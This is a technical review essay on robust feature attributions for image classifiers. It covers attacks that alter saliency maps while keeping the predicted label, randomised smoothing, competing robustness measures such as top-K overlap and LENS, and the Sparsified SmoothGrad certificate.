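# Certified and trained defences for robust feature attributions, and their limits

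## Feature attributions, small perturbations and randomised smoothing

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each input feature mattered to a particular prediction by a machine-learning model. For an image, the features are pixels, and the scores form a saliency map, whose bright areas mark the pixels that mattered most. People use these maps to debug and audit models, and sometimes as results in their own right. For example, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) cites a medical system that uses gradient-based maps to mark signs of disease in photographs of the retina.

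In 2017 researchers showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can rearrange its saliency map while the predicted label stays the same. Some defences developed since then train the network or adjust the explanation so that attacks succeed less often. Others come with a proof that no change below a stated size can change the map by much. Most of these proofs use randomised smoothing, a technique first developed to protect predicted labels.

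### Ways of computing an attribution

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers (150,528 of them for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image), computes a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction, relative to some baseline input. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they interpret "contribution". Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, sort the methods into those that send a signal backwards through the network, those that weight the activity of an inner layer, and those that change the input and observe the output.

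One of the earliest feature attribution methods for deep networks is the plain gradient map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear model, with score w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear approximation fits it close to any given image, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map shows the absolute value of each pixel's derivative, or the largest absolute value across the three channels for a colour image. A single backward pass computes all the derivatives.

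A derivative is local, so it can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output depends only on x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from baseline to input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is ½ and the change is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is the full increase in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

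Plain gradient maps also look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) average the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and they saw little further change beyond about 50 copies. They had to judge this by eye because nobody has a correct saliency map to compare against, a problem that recurs throughout the subject.

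Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on an inner layer instead. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly the layer responds to some pattern at each location. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a grid and averages these gradients to get that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in two common networks.

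In their general forms, LIME and SHAP only need to run the model and do not use its gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words. LIME removes random subsets of these, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model with a limited number of non-zero coefficients, giving most weight to samples close to the original. The coefficients are the attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. The attribution of feature i is a weighted average, over all subsets of the other features, of the change in the expected prediction when i joins the subset. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice SHAP samples them. Lundberg and Lee also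 show that a regression like LIME's recovers the Shapley values under a particular choice of sample weights, which differs from LIME's heuristic choice.

All of these are post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the model is trained and don't affect its predictions. In an intrinsically interpretable network, the explanation is a step in the prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one part of the network estimates ten clinical concepts from a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a second part grades the arthritis from those ten numbers alone. If a doctor corrects the bone-spur number, the grade can change.

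### Attacks that keep the label

Any statement about small perturbations needs a measure of size. For a change δ to the input, the ℓ0 norm counts the features that change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature. Adding 0.01 to each of 100 pixel values gives norms of 100, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, respectively.

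Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, posed the attribution attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and seeks the perturbation with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε that changes the attribution map most without changing the predicted label. Their algorithm takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases a chosen measure of change to the map, and clips the result to within ε where necessary. It then returns the image with the largest measured change among those that kept the original label. They tried three measures: the importance lost by the k pixels that scored highest at the start, the distance the map's centre of mass moves, and the importance concentrated in a region the attacker chooses. With the third, they moved the bright part of the map for a picture of a trailer truck onto a cloud above the truck, and the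 network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

They ran the first two versions on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, against the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a method that passes relevance backwards through the layers). No label changed and the network's confidence barely moved, yet the maps changed far more than under random noise of the same size. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three. Random noise alone, which moved every pixel value up or down by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, left fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 top-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. Since the general shape of the maps survived this noise, much of that loss is probably top scores shifting to nearby pixels rather than to another part of the picture. Even so, ordinary camera noise could cause some of the fragility without an attacker.

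Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and aimed at a complete target map. Their attack searches for an image x′ near x that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation, hᵗ the map the attacker wants, g the network's vector of class outputs, and γ a weight that balances the two aims. They could give a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. In another case the target map was an image of a sentence announcing that the explanation had been manipulated. Over 100 images for each of six attribution methods, every label held, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001, so the attack preserved nearly all the class probabilities along with the winning label.

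Both papers make much the same assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do (the threat model). The attacker knows the network and the attribution method well enough to compute gradients through them, and can slightly alter a single input, but cannot change the weights, the training data or the code that draws the map. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) define a successful attack as one where f(x) ≈ f(x′) but g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′), where f is here the model and g the explanation. A bound on input changes does not protect against an adversary who alters the model itself. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) derives that retraining a model can manipulate its explanations arbitrarily.

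### Why the map can swing while the score stands still

A small network can compute the function max(x₁, x₂). At (1.01, 1.00), its value is 1.01 and its gradient is (1, 0), so the gradient attributes the output entirely to x₁. At (1.00, 1.01), the value is also 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each coordinate by 0.01 therefore reverses the attribution without changing the output.

Image networks are full of such creases. Many use the ReLU, max(0, z), as their basic non-linear part, so the class score consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and the gradient jumps from one piece to the next. Smilkov and colleagues observed this by moving from one image to another along a segment so short that the two ends looked identical. The derivative for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the way, although the network classified every image on the segment correctly.

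Dombrowski and colleagues made the geometry exact. All the inputs with the same output as x form a surface, like a contour line on a map but in many more dimensions, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who wants to preserve the output has to travel along it. Where the surface is nearly flat the perpendicular hardly turns; where it bends sharply, a short trip is enough to swing it round. To keep the curvature finite they replace the ReLU by the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^{βz}), a rounded version whose corner grows sharper as β increases. For the gradient map h, scaled to length 1, they prove that

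‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀).

Here p and p₀ are nearby points on the surface, d is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, λ_max is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem also requires that the gradient does not shrink to zero nearby. Because d can be much larger than the straight-line (ℓ2) distance between the two images, a tiny ℓ2 distance does not by itself keep the bound small.

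Ghorbani and colleagues argue along similar lines from second derivatives. To a first approximation, the gradient changes by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For a linear model H is zero, so no attack can change the map. For a score of the form q(w·x), where q is a curved function, the worst perturbation within ε changes each gradient entry by a proportion that grows with the number of pixels. Consistent with this, they found that maps were harder to change for small CIFAR-10 images than for ImageNet images. But the toy model is weaker evidence than it looks, because every entry changes by the same proportion, so a map scaled to a fixed total would not change. The ranking of features can change only in a network with more than one such unit.

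On either account the attribution method is working correctly. The gradient map gives the network's sensitivity at x and at x′, and the two differ. Ghorbani and colleagues make this point and trace the fragility to the network. A defender can either make the network's function less curved or compute the explanation from a smoother version of it. Dombrowski and colleagues took the second approach, leaving the predicting network alone and computing the map from a copy with softplus units and a β of about 1. This largely undid the manipulations and also held up much better when the attack targeted the softened copy directly. SmoothGrad performed about as well but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

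The max function shows why averaging helps. If we add independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 to both coordinates and average the gradients, the map becomes roughly (0.53, 0.47) at the first point and (0.47, 0.53) at the second. The two maps now differ slightly instead of completely, though the order of the two features still flips.

### Randomised smoothing of a classifier

The same averaging, applied to labels, leads to a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a second classifier, g, from it:

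1. Make many copies of the input x and add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Run f on all the copies and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label. This is g's prediction.
4. Let pA be the probability that f returns this label under the noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every input within an ℓ2 distance R of x, where

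R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If f gives label A to 90 per cent of the noisy copies and label B to 10 per cent, with σ = 0.25, then R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of that length could change one value by about 82 of the 255 brightness levels, or a hundred values by about 8 levels each. Doubling σ would double R if pA and pB stayed the same, but f usually makes more mistakes under heavier noise.

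Shifting the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues work out the worst case. With two classes, among all classifiers that give label A to a share pA of the old cloud, the one that gives it to the smallest share of the new cloud has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. That smallest share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.2 leaves label A with at least Φ(1.28 − 0.8), about 68 per cent of the vote. At length 0.32 this lower bound falls to one half and the guarantee ends. The argument assumes nothing about the internal structure of f, so it covers a network of any size or design. No one can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because f could be the worst-case classifier.

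Randomised smoothing takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top label and 100,000 more to put a lower bound on pA, taking pB as 1 − pA. The chance that the sampling yields a false radius is at most 0.1 per cent, and the procedure abstains when the lower bound is one half or less. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per image. They also had to train f on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones tends to fail under the noise. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67 per cent of images correctly, and 49 per cent were both correct and certified at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44 per cent correctly, and 12 per cent were certified at radius 3.

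A proven radius of this kind is a certificate, a bound that holds for every perturbation up to the stated size, including those from attacks not yet invented. Empirical robustness means that a defence has withstood the attacks its designers tried. For labels, the most successful empirical defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to be as damaging as possible. Cohen and colleagues note, however, that stronger attacks later broke many other empirical defences that had looked sound. The support for the softened maps of Dombrowski and colleagues is also empirical. A missing certificate does not show that an attack exists, because the bound allows for the worst possible f and the actual network may be much more robust.

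Certificates also tend to cover smaller changes than the attacks use. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues can change each value in an image by up to 8 levels. If it changed every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by that much, the perturbation would have an ℓ2 length of about 12, whereas the certified radii in the ImageNet results above are between 0.5 and 3.

The radius R applies only to the label that g returns, not to any saliency map, but the underlying mathematics is more general. Averaging any function of the input with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise, then applying Φ⁻¹, gives a result that changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ. A pixel's importance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is such a function, and SmoothGrad already averages importances over noisy copies of the input. Levine and colleagues combined this bound with SmoothGrad's averaging to build a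 certified variant, Sparsified SmoothGrad.

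## How the robustness of an attribution is measured

Attribution robustness is how little an attribution map changes under bounded changes to the input. To measure it, a researcher must choose how to compare two maps and which perturbed inputs to use. Papers differ on both choices, so the same method on the same network can look robust in one paper and fragile in another.

### Comparing two maps

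Suppose an attribution method gives five features the scores A = (10, 4, 3, 2, 1). One perturbation of the input changes the map to B = (10, 2, 3, 4, 1), where the second and fourth features have swapped scores. Another changes it to C = (6, 5, 4, 3, 2), which has the same order as A but more even scores. All three maps add up to 20. These are the usual ways of comparing them:

- Top-K overlap is the number of features among the K highest-scored in both maps, |S ∩ T|, where S and T are the two sets of K features. Many papers divide it by K. With K = 2, features 1 and 2 lead in both A and C, but features 1 and 4 lead in B.
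- Kendall's rank correlation looks at every pair of features. It is τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2) for n features without ties. Three of the ten pairs change order between A and B, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.
- Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the change in feature i's rank. In B two features move two places each, which gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.
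- Cosine similarity is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), the cosine of the angle between the maps a and b. It equals 1 if one map is a positive multiple of the other.
- The ℓp distance is (Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), the ℓp norm of the difference between the maps.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.4 | 1 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.92 |
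| ℓ1 distance | 4 | 8 |
| ℓ2 distance | 2.83 | 4.47 |

By overlap and rank correlation, B changed and C did not change at all. By cosine similarity and distance, C changed more than B.

Levine and colleagues prefer ranks to scores. Software nearly always rescales a saliency map before displaying it, and often clips the highest values so that more than a few pixels are visible. The absolute scores therefore mean little to someone looking at the picture. This is a good reason to use ranks for images, but a weaker one for a table of five loan criteria, where a reader may well care that the first criterion's share of the total fell from 50 to 30 per cent. Rank correlation also has a problem on images, because it counts every pair of pixels equally and most pairs consist of two pixels that hardly matter.

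Numbers from different papers may not be comparable even when the measure has the same name. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses overlap, Kendall's correlation and cosine similarity, and describes Kendall's correlation as the proportion of pairs in the same order. On that scale B scores 0.7 instead of 0.4. Overlap also depends on K. Two unrelated maps have K²/n top features in common on average, which is 2 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image but 20 per cent of the top fifth.

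### Choosing the perturbed inputs

An attacker will look for the worst perturbation, so Levine and colleagues define the robustness of a map as the smallest overlap within an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ:

R*(x, K) = min R(x, x̃, K) over all x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ,

where R is the top-K overlap between the maps of x and x̃. Suppose that a perturbation of length 0.1 produces map B, one of length 0.2 produces map C, and all other perturbations leave A unchanged. Then R* with K = 2 is 1 for a radius of 0.2 and 2 for a radius of 0.05. An attack that found only C would report an overlap of 2, which is too optimistic. In general an attack gives an upper limit on R* and a certificate gives a lower limit. Levine and colleagues expect the exact value to be intractable for most modern networks, and they prove a lower bound instead.

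A local Lipschitz constant measures the change in the map per unit of change in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, credit the first such measure for explanations to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in 2018 and write it as

L(x) = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where g is the attribution and x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted label. In the example the ratio is 2.83/0.1 = 28.3 for B and 4.47/0.2 = 22.4 for C. B is now the worse case, although its ℓ2 distance is smaller, because a smaller perturbation produced it.

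This constant can be infinite for a plain gradient map of a ReLU network. For example, the gradients of max(x₁, x₂) at two inputs on opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂ are 1.41 apart, however close the inputs are. The ratio of gradient distance to input distance is therefore about 100 for inputs 0.014 apart and about 1,000 for inputs ten times closer.

Researchers often estimate the constant from a few random draws. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, scales each map to ℓ2 length 1, so multiplying all the scores by ten makes no difference. It then draws ten perturbations with every entry between −0.02 and 0.02, and reports the largest ratio. It describes the result as a sampled approximation, not a worst-case bound. The worst case could be much larger, since Ghorbani and colleagues found that their attacks changed maps far more than random noise of the same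 size. Other measures, such as a formula in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) for the distance between maps, average over the neighbourhood. An average indicates the typical effect of ordinary noise, but it can hide a single direction that an attacker could exploit.

### Fidelity, adversarial accuracy and another kind of stability

Some papers on robust explanations measure something else entirely. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, explain a complex model f by fitting a simple model E, such as a linear model or a set of rules, to a whole dataset or a region of it. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which E and f give the same output, and its worst case over a set Δ of allowed shifts is

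min over δ in Δ of P[E(x + δ) = f(x + δ)].

If the explanation E matches the model f on all five inputs of a tiny dataset, its fidelity is 1. If some allowed shift leaves them agreeing on only three, the worst-case fidelity is at most 0.6. Fidelity compares an explanation with a model, whereas attribution robustness compares two explanations. A single linear E has the same coefficients for every input, so their top-K overlap is always perfect, whatever the fidelity. Lakkaraju and colleagues also run a separate test closer to attribution robustness, in which they add noise to the data, fit the explanation again, and compare the two sets of coefficients or rules.

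Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has perturbed them to cause mistakes. In *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020) measure it with an attack of five gradient steps that may change each pixel value by 1 to 4 levels out of 255. They use saliency maps to train the classifier, but they distinguish this from trying to make attributions robust, and adversarial accuracy does not measure the maps. An attribution attack changes the map but keeps the predicted label, so a classifier with perfect adversarial accuracy could still have maps that an attacker can rearrange.

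| Work | Optimises | Certifies | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Nothing; averages maps over noisy copies | A lower bound on top-K overlap within an ℓ2 ball | Certified overlap, and overlap under attack |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | A bound on the worst-case mismatch between explanation and model | No bound for a given input | Fidelity on original and shifted data; similarity after refitting |
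| Mangla and colleagues | Classification loss on images perturbed with the help of saliency maps | Nothing | Adversarial accuracy |

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" in a further sense. It treats an explanation as a set of selected features, which is stable if adding as many as r more features rarely or never changes the prediction. Two maps that overlap heavily can still differ in this kind of stability. In one example, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same parts of an image, but their stability rates at r = 2 were very different.

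### When a map ought to change

A robustness score needs to be paired with a measure of faithfulness, which is whether the explanation identifies the features the model relies on. A method that ignores the network and always marks the same patch in the centre of the picture is perfectly robust. Its overlap is K out of K, its rank correlations and cosine similarity are 1, its Lipschitz constant is 0, and it can be certified at any radius. However, it is useless for explaining any of the network's predictions.

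Smoothing moves attributions toward the extreme case of the constant map. As the noise grows, the sets of noisy copies around two different images overlap more, and the averaged maps become more alike. There is some evidence that robustness trades off against faithfulness at ordinary settings too. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tested faithfulness (which they call fidelity) by replacing random sets of pixels with baseline values and correlating the change in the class score with the total attribution of those pixels. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method they tested but the least faithful, while Integrated Gradients was less robust and more faithful. They raise the trade-off as a question, which seems right for a comparison of a handful of methods on small networks and chest X-rays. The faithfulness scores are also uncertain, because replacing half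 the pixels of an image, as they did for MNIST (handwritten digits), produces images unlike any in the training data.

A related objection to requiring stability whenever the label stays the same is that a network can reach that label in a different way, and a faithful map should then change. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to separate two rings of points. Some perturbed points kept their label, but their internal representations moved close to those of the other class. The local Lipschitz constant counts any resulting change in the map as instability.

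Agarwal and colleagues propose three ratios that take the model's behaviour into account. They divide the relative change in each feature's score by the relative change in the input, the relative change in the network's internal representation, or the absolute change in its output scores. They compared explanation methods on three tabular datasets of personal data (credit, bail and income), using 100 test points from each dataset and 50 perturbations of each point. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output ratios, by 12.7 per cent on average.

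The output version gives a very high instability score to the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, because the attack replaces the whole map while barely changing the outputs. The representation version might give the same attack a low score if the inner-layer representations changed a lot. All three ratios also give a lot of weight to features that hardly matter. Between maps A and C, the least important feature goes from 1 to 2, a change of 100 per cent, which contributes nearly two-thirds of the squared total.

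Kiourti and colleagues restrict which inputs they compare instead of dividing by the change in the model's output. They count x̃ as similar to x only if it is close in ℓ2 distance and the score of the predicted class differs by at most δ. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, is the average ℓ2 distance between the attribution map of x and those of similar inputs. To find these inputs, they train a separate image generator for each test image, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

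Kiourti and colleagues then compared well-trained networks with networks trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the well-trained network was 84 per cent accurate and the briefly trained one 57 per cent. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained network and fourth on the other, while the new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both. The researchers take this as evidence that the new measure isolates the attribution method from the quality of the network.

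I don't think a consistent ranking alone supports that conclusion. Ghorbani and colleagues traced much of the fragility to the network, and if they are right, a method's robustness should depend on which network it explains. The examples also use δ = 5. These scores are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 5 with the other classes fixed multiplies the odds of the predicted class by about 150, and inputs that far apart are only loosely similar. Because the measure is an average, it can also miss the rare input that an attacker would search for.

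Researchers have not settled on one definition of attribution robustness. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews several, including one under which the explanation must change little only when *unimportant* features vary slightly. This definition lets the explanation change when an important feature does, but applying it requires already knowing which features are important, and the explanation is supposed to reveal that.

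### Small shifts in position

Overlap can also be too strict. If the scores (9, 1, 8, 1, 1) shift one place to the right, they become (1, 9, 1, 8, 1). The top two features change from 1 and 3 to 2 and 4, so the overlap is zero, yet a person would hardly notice the same shift in an image. How much overlap is lost depends on how scattered the top pixels are. A solid 32 by 32 block shifted by one pixel keeps 97 per cent of its overlap, while a pattern of isolated dots can lose all of it. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so they behave more like the dots.

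Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024), argue that this makes attributions look more fragile than they are, to the point where random noise can pass for a strong attack. Their remedy is a family of locality-sensitive measures called LENS. Let S be the original top-k pixels, T the top-k pixels after the perturbation, and N_w(S) every pixel within w rows and w columns of a pixel in S. Then

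LENS precision = |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k and LENS recall = |T ∩ N_w(S)| / k.

Precision is the share of the old top pixels with a new one nearby, and recall is the share of the new top pixels with an old one nearby. Both equal ordinary overlap when w = 0, and both are 1 for the shifted row above when w = 1. Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's score with the average over the (2w + 1) by (2w + 1) window around it. They prove that this averaging never increases the ℓ2 distance between two maps, so existing upper bounds on that distance still hold after averaging.

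They also use a "diverse" top k, which repeatedly takes the highest-scoring remaining pixel and rules out its neighbours, so that the chosen pixels cover several parts of the object.

LENS scores are much higher than ordinary overlap. After attacks on Integrated Gradients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), ordinary overlap was around 0.4, while LENS precision with w = 1 was above 0.9. For one photograph of a flower, overlap after the attack was 0.14, LENS recall with w = 2 was 0.40, and the same recall on diverse pixels was 0.95. On ImageNet, with random noise instead of an attack, overlap for Integrated Gradients on a standard network was 0.26 and LENS recall with w = 3 was 0.71.

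Some of this increase is automatic, because widening the window can never lower the score. A 7 by 7 window contains 49 pixels, so 1,000 such windows contain 49,000, nearly as many as the whole ImageNet picture. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels would therefore score about 0.6 with w = 3, compared with 0.02 for ordinary overlap. The flower photographs are only 128 by 128 pixels, so random sets of the same size would score nearly 0.8 on them with w = 2. Choosing diverse pixels spreads them out and raises the chance level further, so 0.95 is a much weaker result than the comparison with 0.14 suggests.

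A better test of the measure is whether it separates attacks from noise. For Integrated Gradients on a smaller ImageNet network, ordinary overlap was 0.05 after an attack aimed at the top pixels and 0.31 after random noise. LENS recall with w = 3 was 0.28 after the attack and 0.85 after noise. Noise therefore moved most of the top pixels only slightly, while the attack moved them to other parts of the picture. LENS shows this difference much more clearly than ordinary overlap does. On diverse pixels, recall was 0.73 after the attack and 0.87 after noise, so most of the separation was gone.

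These results support the criticism of overlap as a measure more than the claim that noise does as much damage as an attack. On ImageNet, the attack reduced even ordinary overlap much more than noise did. On Fashion-MNIST, noise reduced overlap about as much as the attack that moves the map's centre of mass (overlaps of 0.54 and 0.56), but less than the attack on the top pixels (0.38).

Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people. Participants saw a flower photograph with two maps, one from the original image and one from a perturbed copy, without knowing which was which. The researchers classed about 70 per cent of the answers as agreeing with LENS and 30 per cent as agreeing with overlap. But the first group included people who thought both maps suited the image although they found them different, and people who preferred the perturbed map. Neither answer means that the participant found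 the maps alike, so the survey only weakly supports LENS as a measure of similarity.

A LENS score may also be high because existing attacks weren't designed to lower it. When Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-pixel attack to target LENS directly, the attack became weaker even when measured by LENS, and they concluded that attacking these measures may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds a strong attack on LENS, scores under attack are only upper bounds on worst-case robustness, and possibly loose ones.

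A certificate for ordinary top-K overlap avoids this difficulty. Every pixel in both top-K sets also counts towards LENS, so LENS precision and recall are never lower than the overlap divided by K. Dividing a proven lower bound on the overlap by K therefore gives a proven lower bound on both precision and recall.

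## The Sparsified SmoothGrad certificate

Levine and colleagues introduced Sparsified SmoothGrad in 2019. To compute a saliency map, it adds noise to many copies of an image, picks out the top-scoring pixels in each copy, and scores every pixel by the share of copies in which it was picked. For a chosen K and radius ρ, the certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of the top K pixels stay in the top K under any perturbation of ℓ2 length up to ρ. The proof bounds how far one averaged score can move, uses that bound to compare pixels in pairs, and then counts how many of the top K an attacker could replace.

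The function h gives each of n pixels a score between 0 and 1. Its exact average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is h̄, and its average over q sampled noisy copies of the input is h̃. "Pixel" here means a single colour value, so n is 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

### How far one score can move

The guarantee of Cohen and colleagues is about labels, and a noisy copy either gets a given label or does not. A saliency score can be anything from 0 to 1. An older smoothing bound, borrowed from differential privacy (the theory of how much a published statistic reveals about any one person's data), already covered numerical scores, but it was loose. Levine and colleagues extended the tight bound to scores with the following lemma:

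|Φ⁻¹(h̄(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(h̄(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂ / σ.

In other words, Φ⁻¹(h̄) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. With σ = 0.2, a perturbation of length 0.03 can change Φ⁻¹(h̄) by at most 0.15. A score of 0.5 therefore stays between 0.44 and 0.56, and a score of 0.9 stays between 0.87 and 0.92.

The proof first replaces the score h(x) with a random two-class classifier H(x), which equals 1 with probability h(x) and 0 otherwise. Over both the noise ε and the randomness in H, the probability that H(x + ε) = 1 is exactly h̄(x). The argument of Cohen and colleagues allows for random classifiers, so it applies to H.

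The remaining step uses the same worst-case argument as for labels. When the noise cloud shifts by δ, the probability falls furthest if H is 1 on a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and 0 elsewhere. At any point z, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is exp(δᵀz/σ² + constant). This ratio increases in the direction of δ and is constant perpendicular to it, so the points where it is lowest form a half-space. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, no other choice of H makes the probability fall further. So h̄(x + δ) is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ). The half-space on the opposite side gives the upper limit, which has a plus sign instead, and applying Φ⁻¹ to both limits completes the proof of the lemma.

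Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, independently proved the same lemma by differentiating h̄. They show that where h̄ = p, its slope is at most the height of the normal curve at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. A half-space is again the worst case. This limit is largest at p = ½ and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Applying Φ⁻¹ to h̄ exactly offsets this variation, so the slope of Φ⁻¹(h̄) is at most 1/σ everywhere. They also prove a simpler bound, that h̄ changes by at most about 0.80‖δ‖/σ. In the example above, this bound allows every score to move by up to 0.12, which is twice the lemma's limit at a score of 0.5 and about four times its limit for a fall from 0.9.

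### When one pixel must keep outranking another

Theorem 1 applies the lemma to two pixels, i and j. If

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ(x)) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄ⱼ(x),

then pixel i scores at least as high as pixel j at every input within ℓ2 distance ρ of x. The shift is 2ρ/σ because, on the Φ⁻¹ scale, the score of i can fall by ρ/σ while the score of j rises by ρ/σ.

The theorem is easy to check for the function max(x₁, x₂). At (1.01, 1.00), averaging its gradient over noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives the two features scores of about 0.53 and 0.47, or 0.071 and −0.071 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. The theorem then guarantees the order of the two features for any ρ up to 0.0071, which is exactly the distance to the line x₁ = x₂, where the order changes. The bound is exact here because a single perturbation lowers one score and raises the other, both at the fastest possible rate. In a photograph, the perturbation that lowers one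 pixel's score most may raise the other pixel's score only slightly, and then the order is safe over a longer distance than the theorem guarantees.

As with labels, the certificate has to rely on sampled copies, so it needs a margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of q independent values between 0 and 1 is off by c or more to 2e^(−2qc²). Adding up this chance over all n pixels and setting the total equal to 1 − p gives

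c = √( ln(2n/(1 − p)) / (2q) ).

With probability at least p, every one of the n sampled scores is then within c of its exact value. The test for two pixels becomes L̂(h̃ᵢ(x)) ≥ h̃ⱼ(x), where

L̂(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c.

This lowers the score of i by the possible sampling error c, applies the shift, and subtracts c again in case the sampled score of j is too low.

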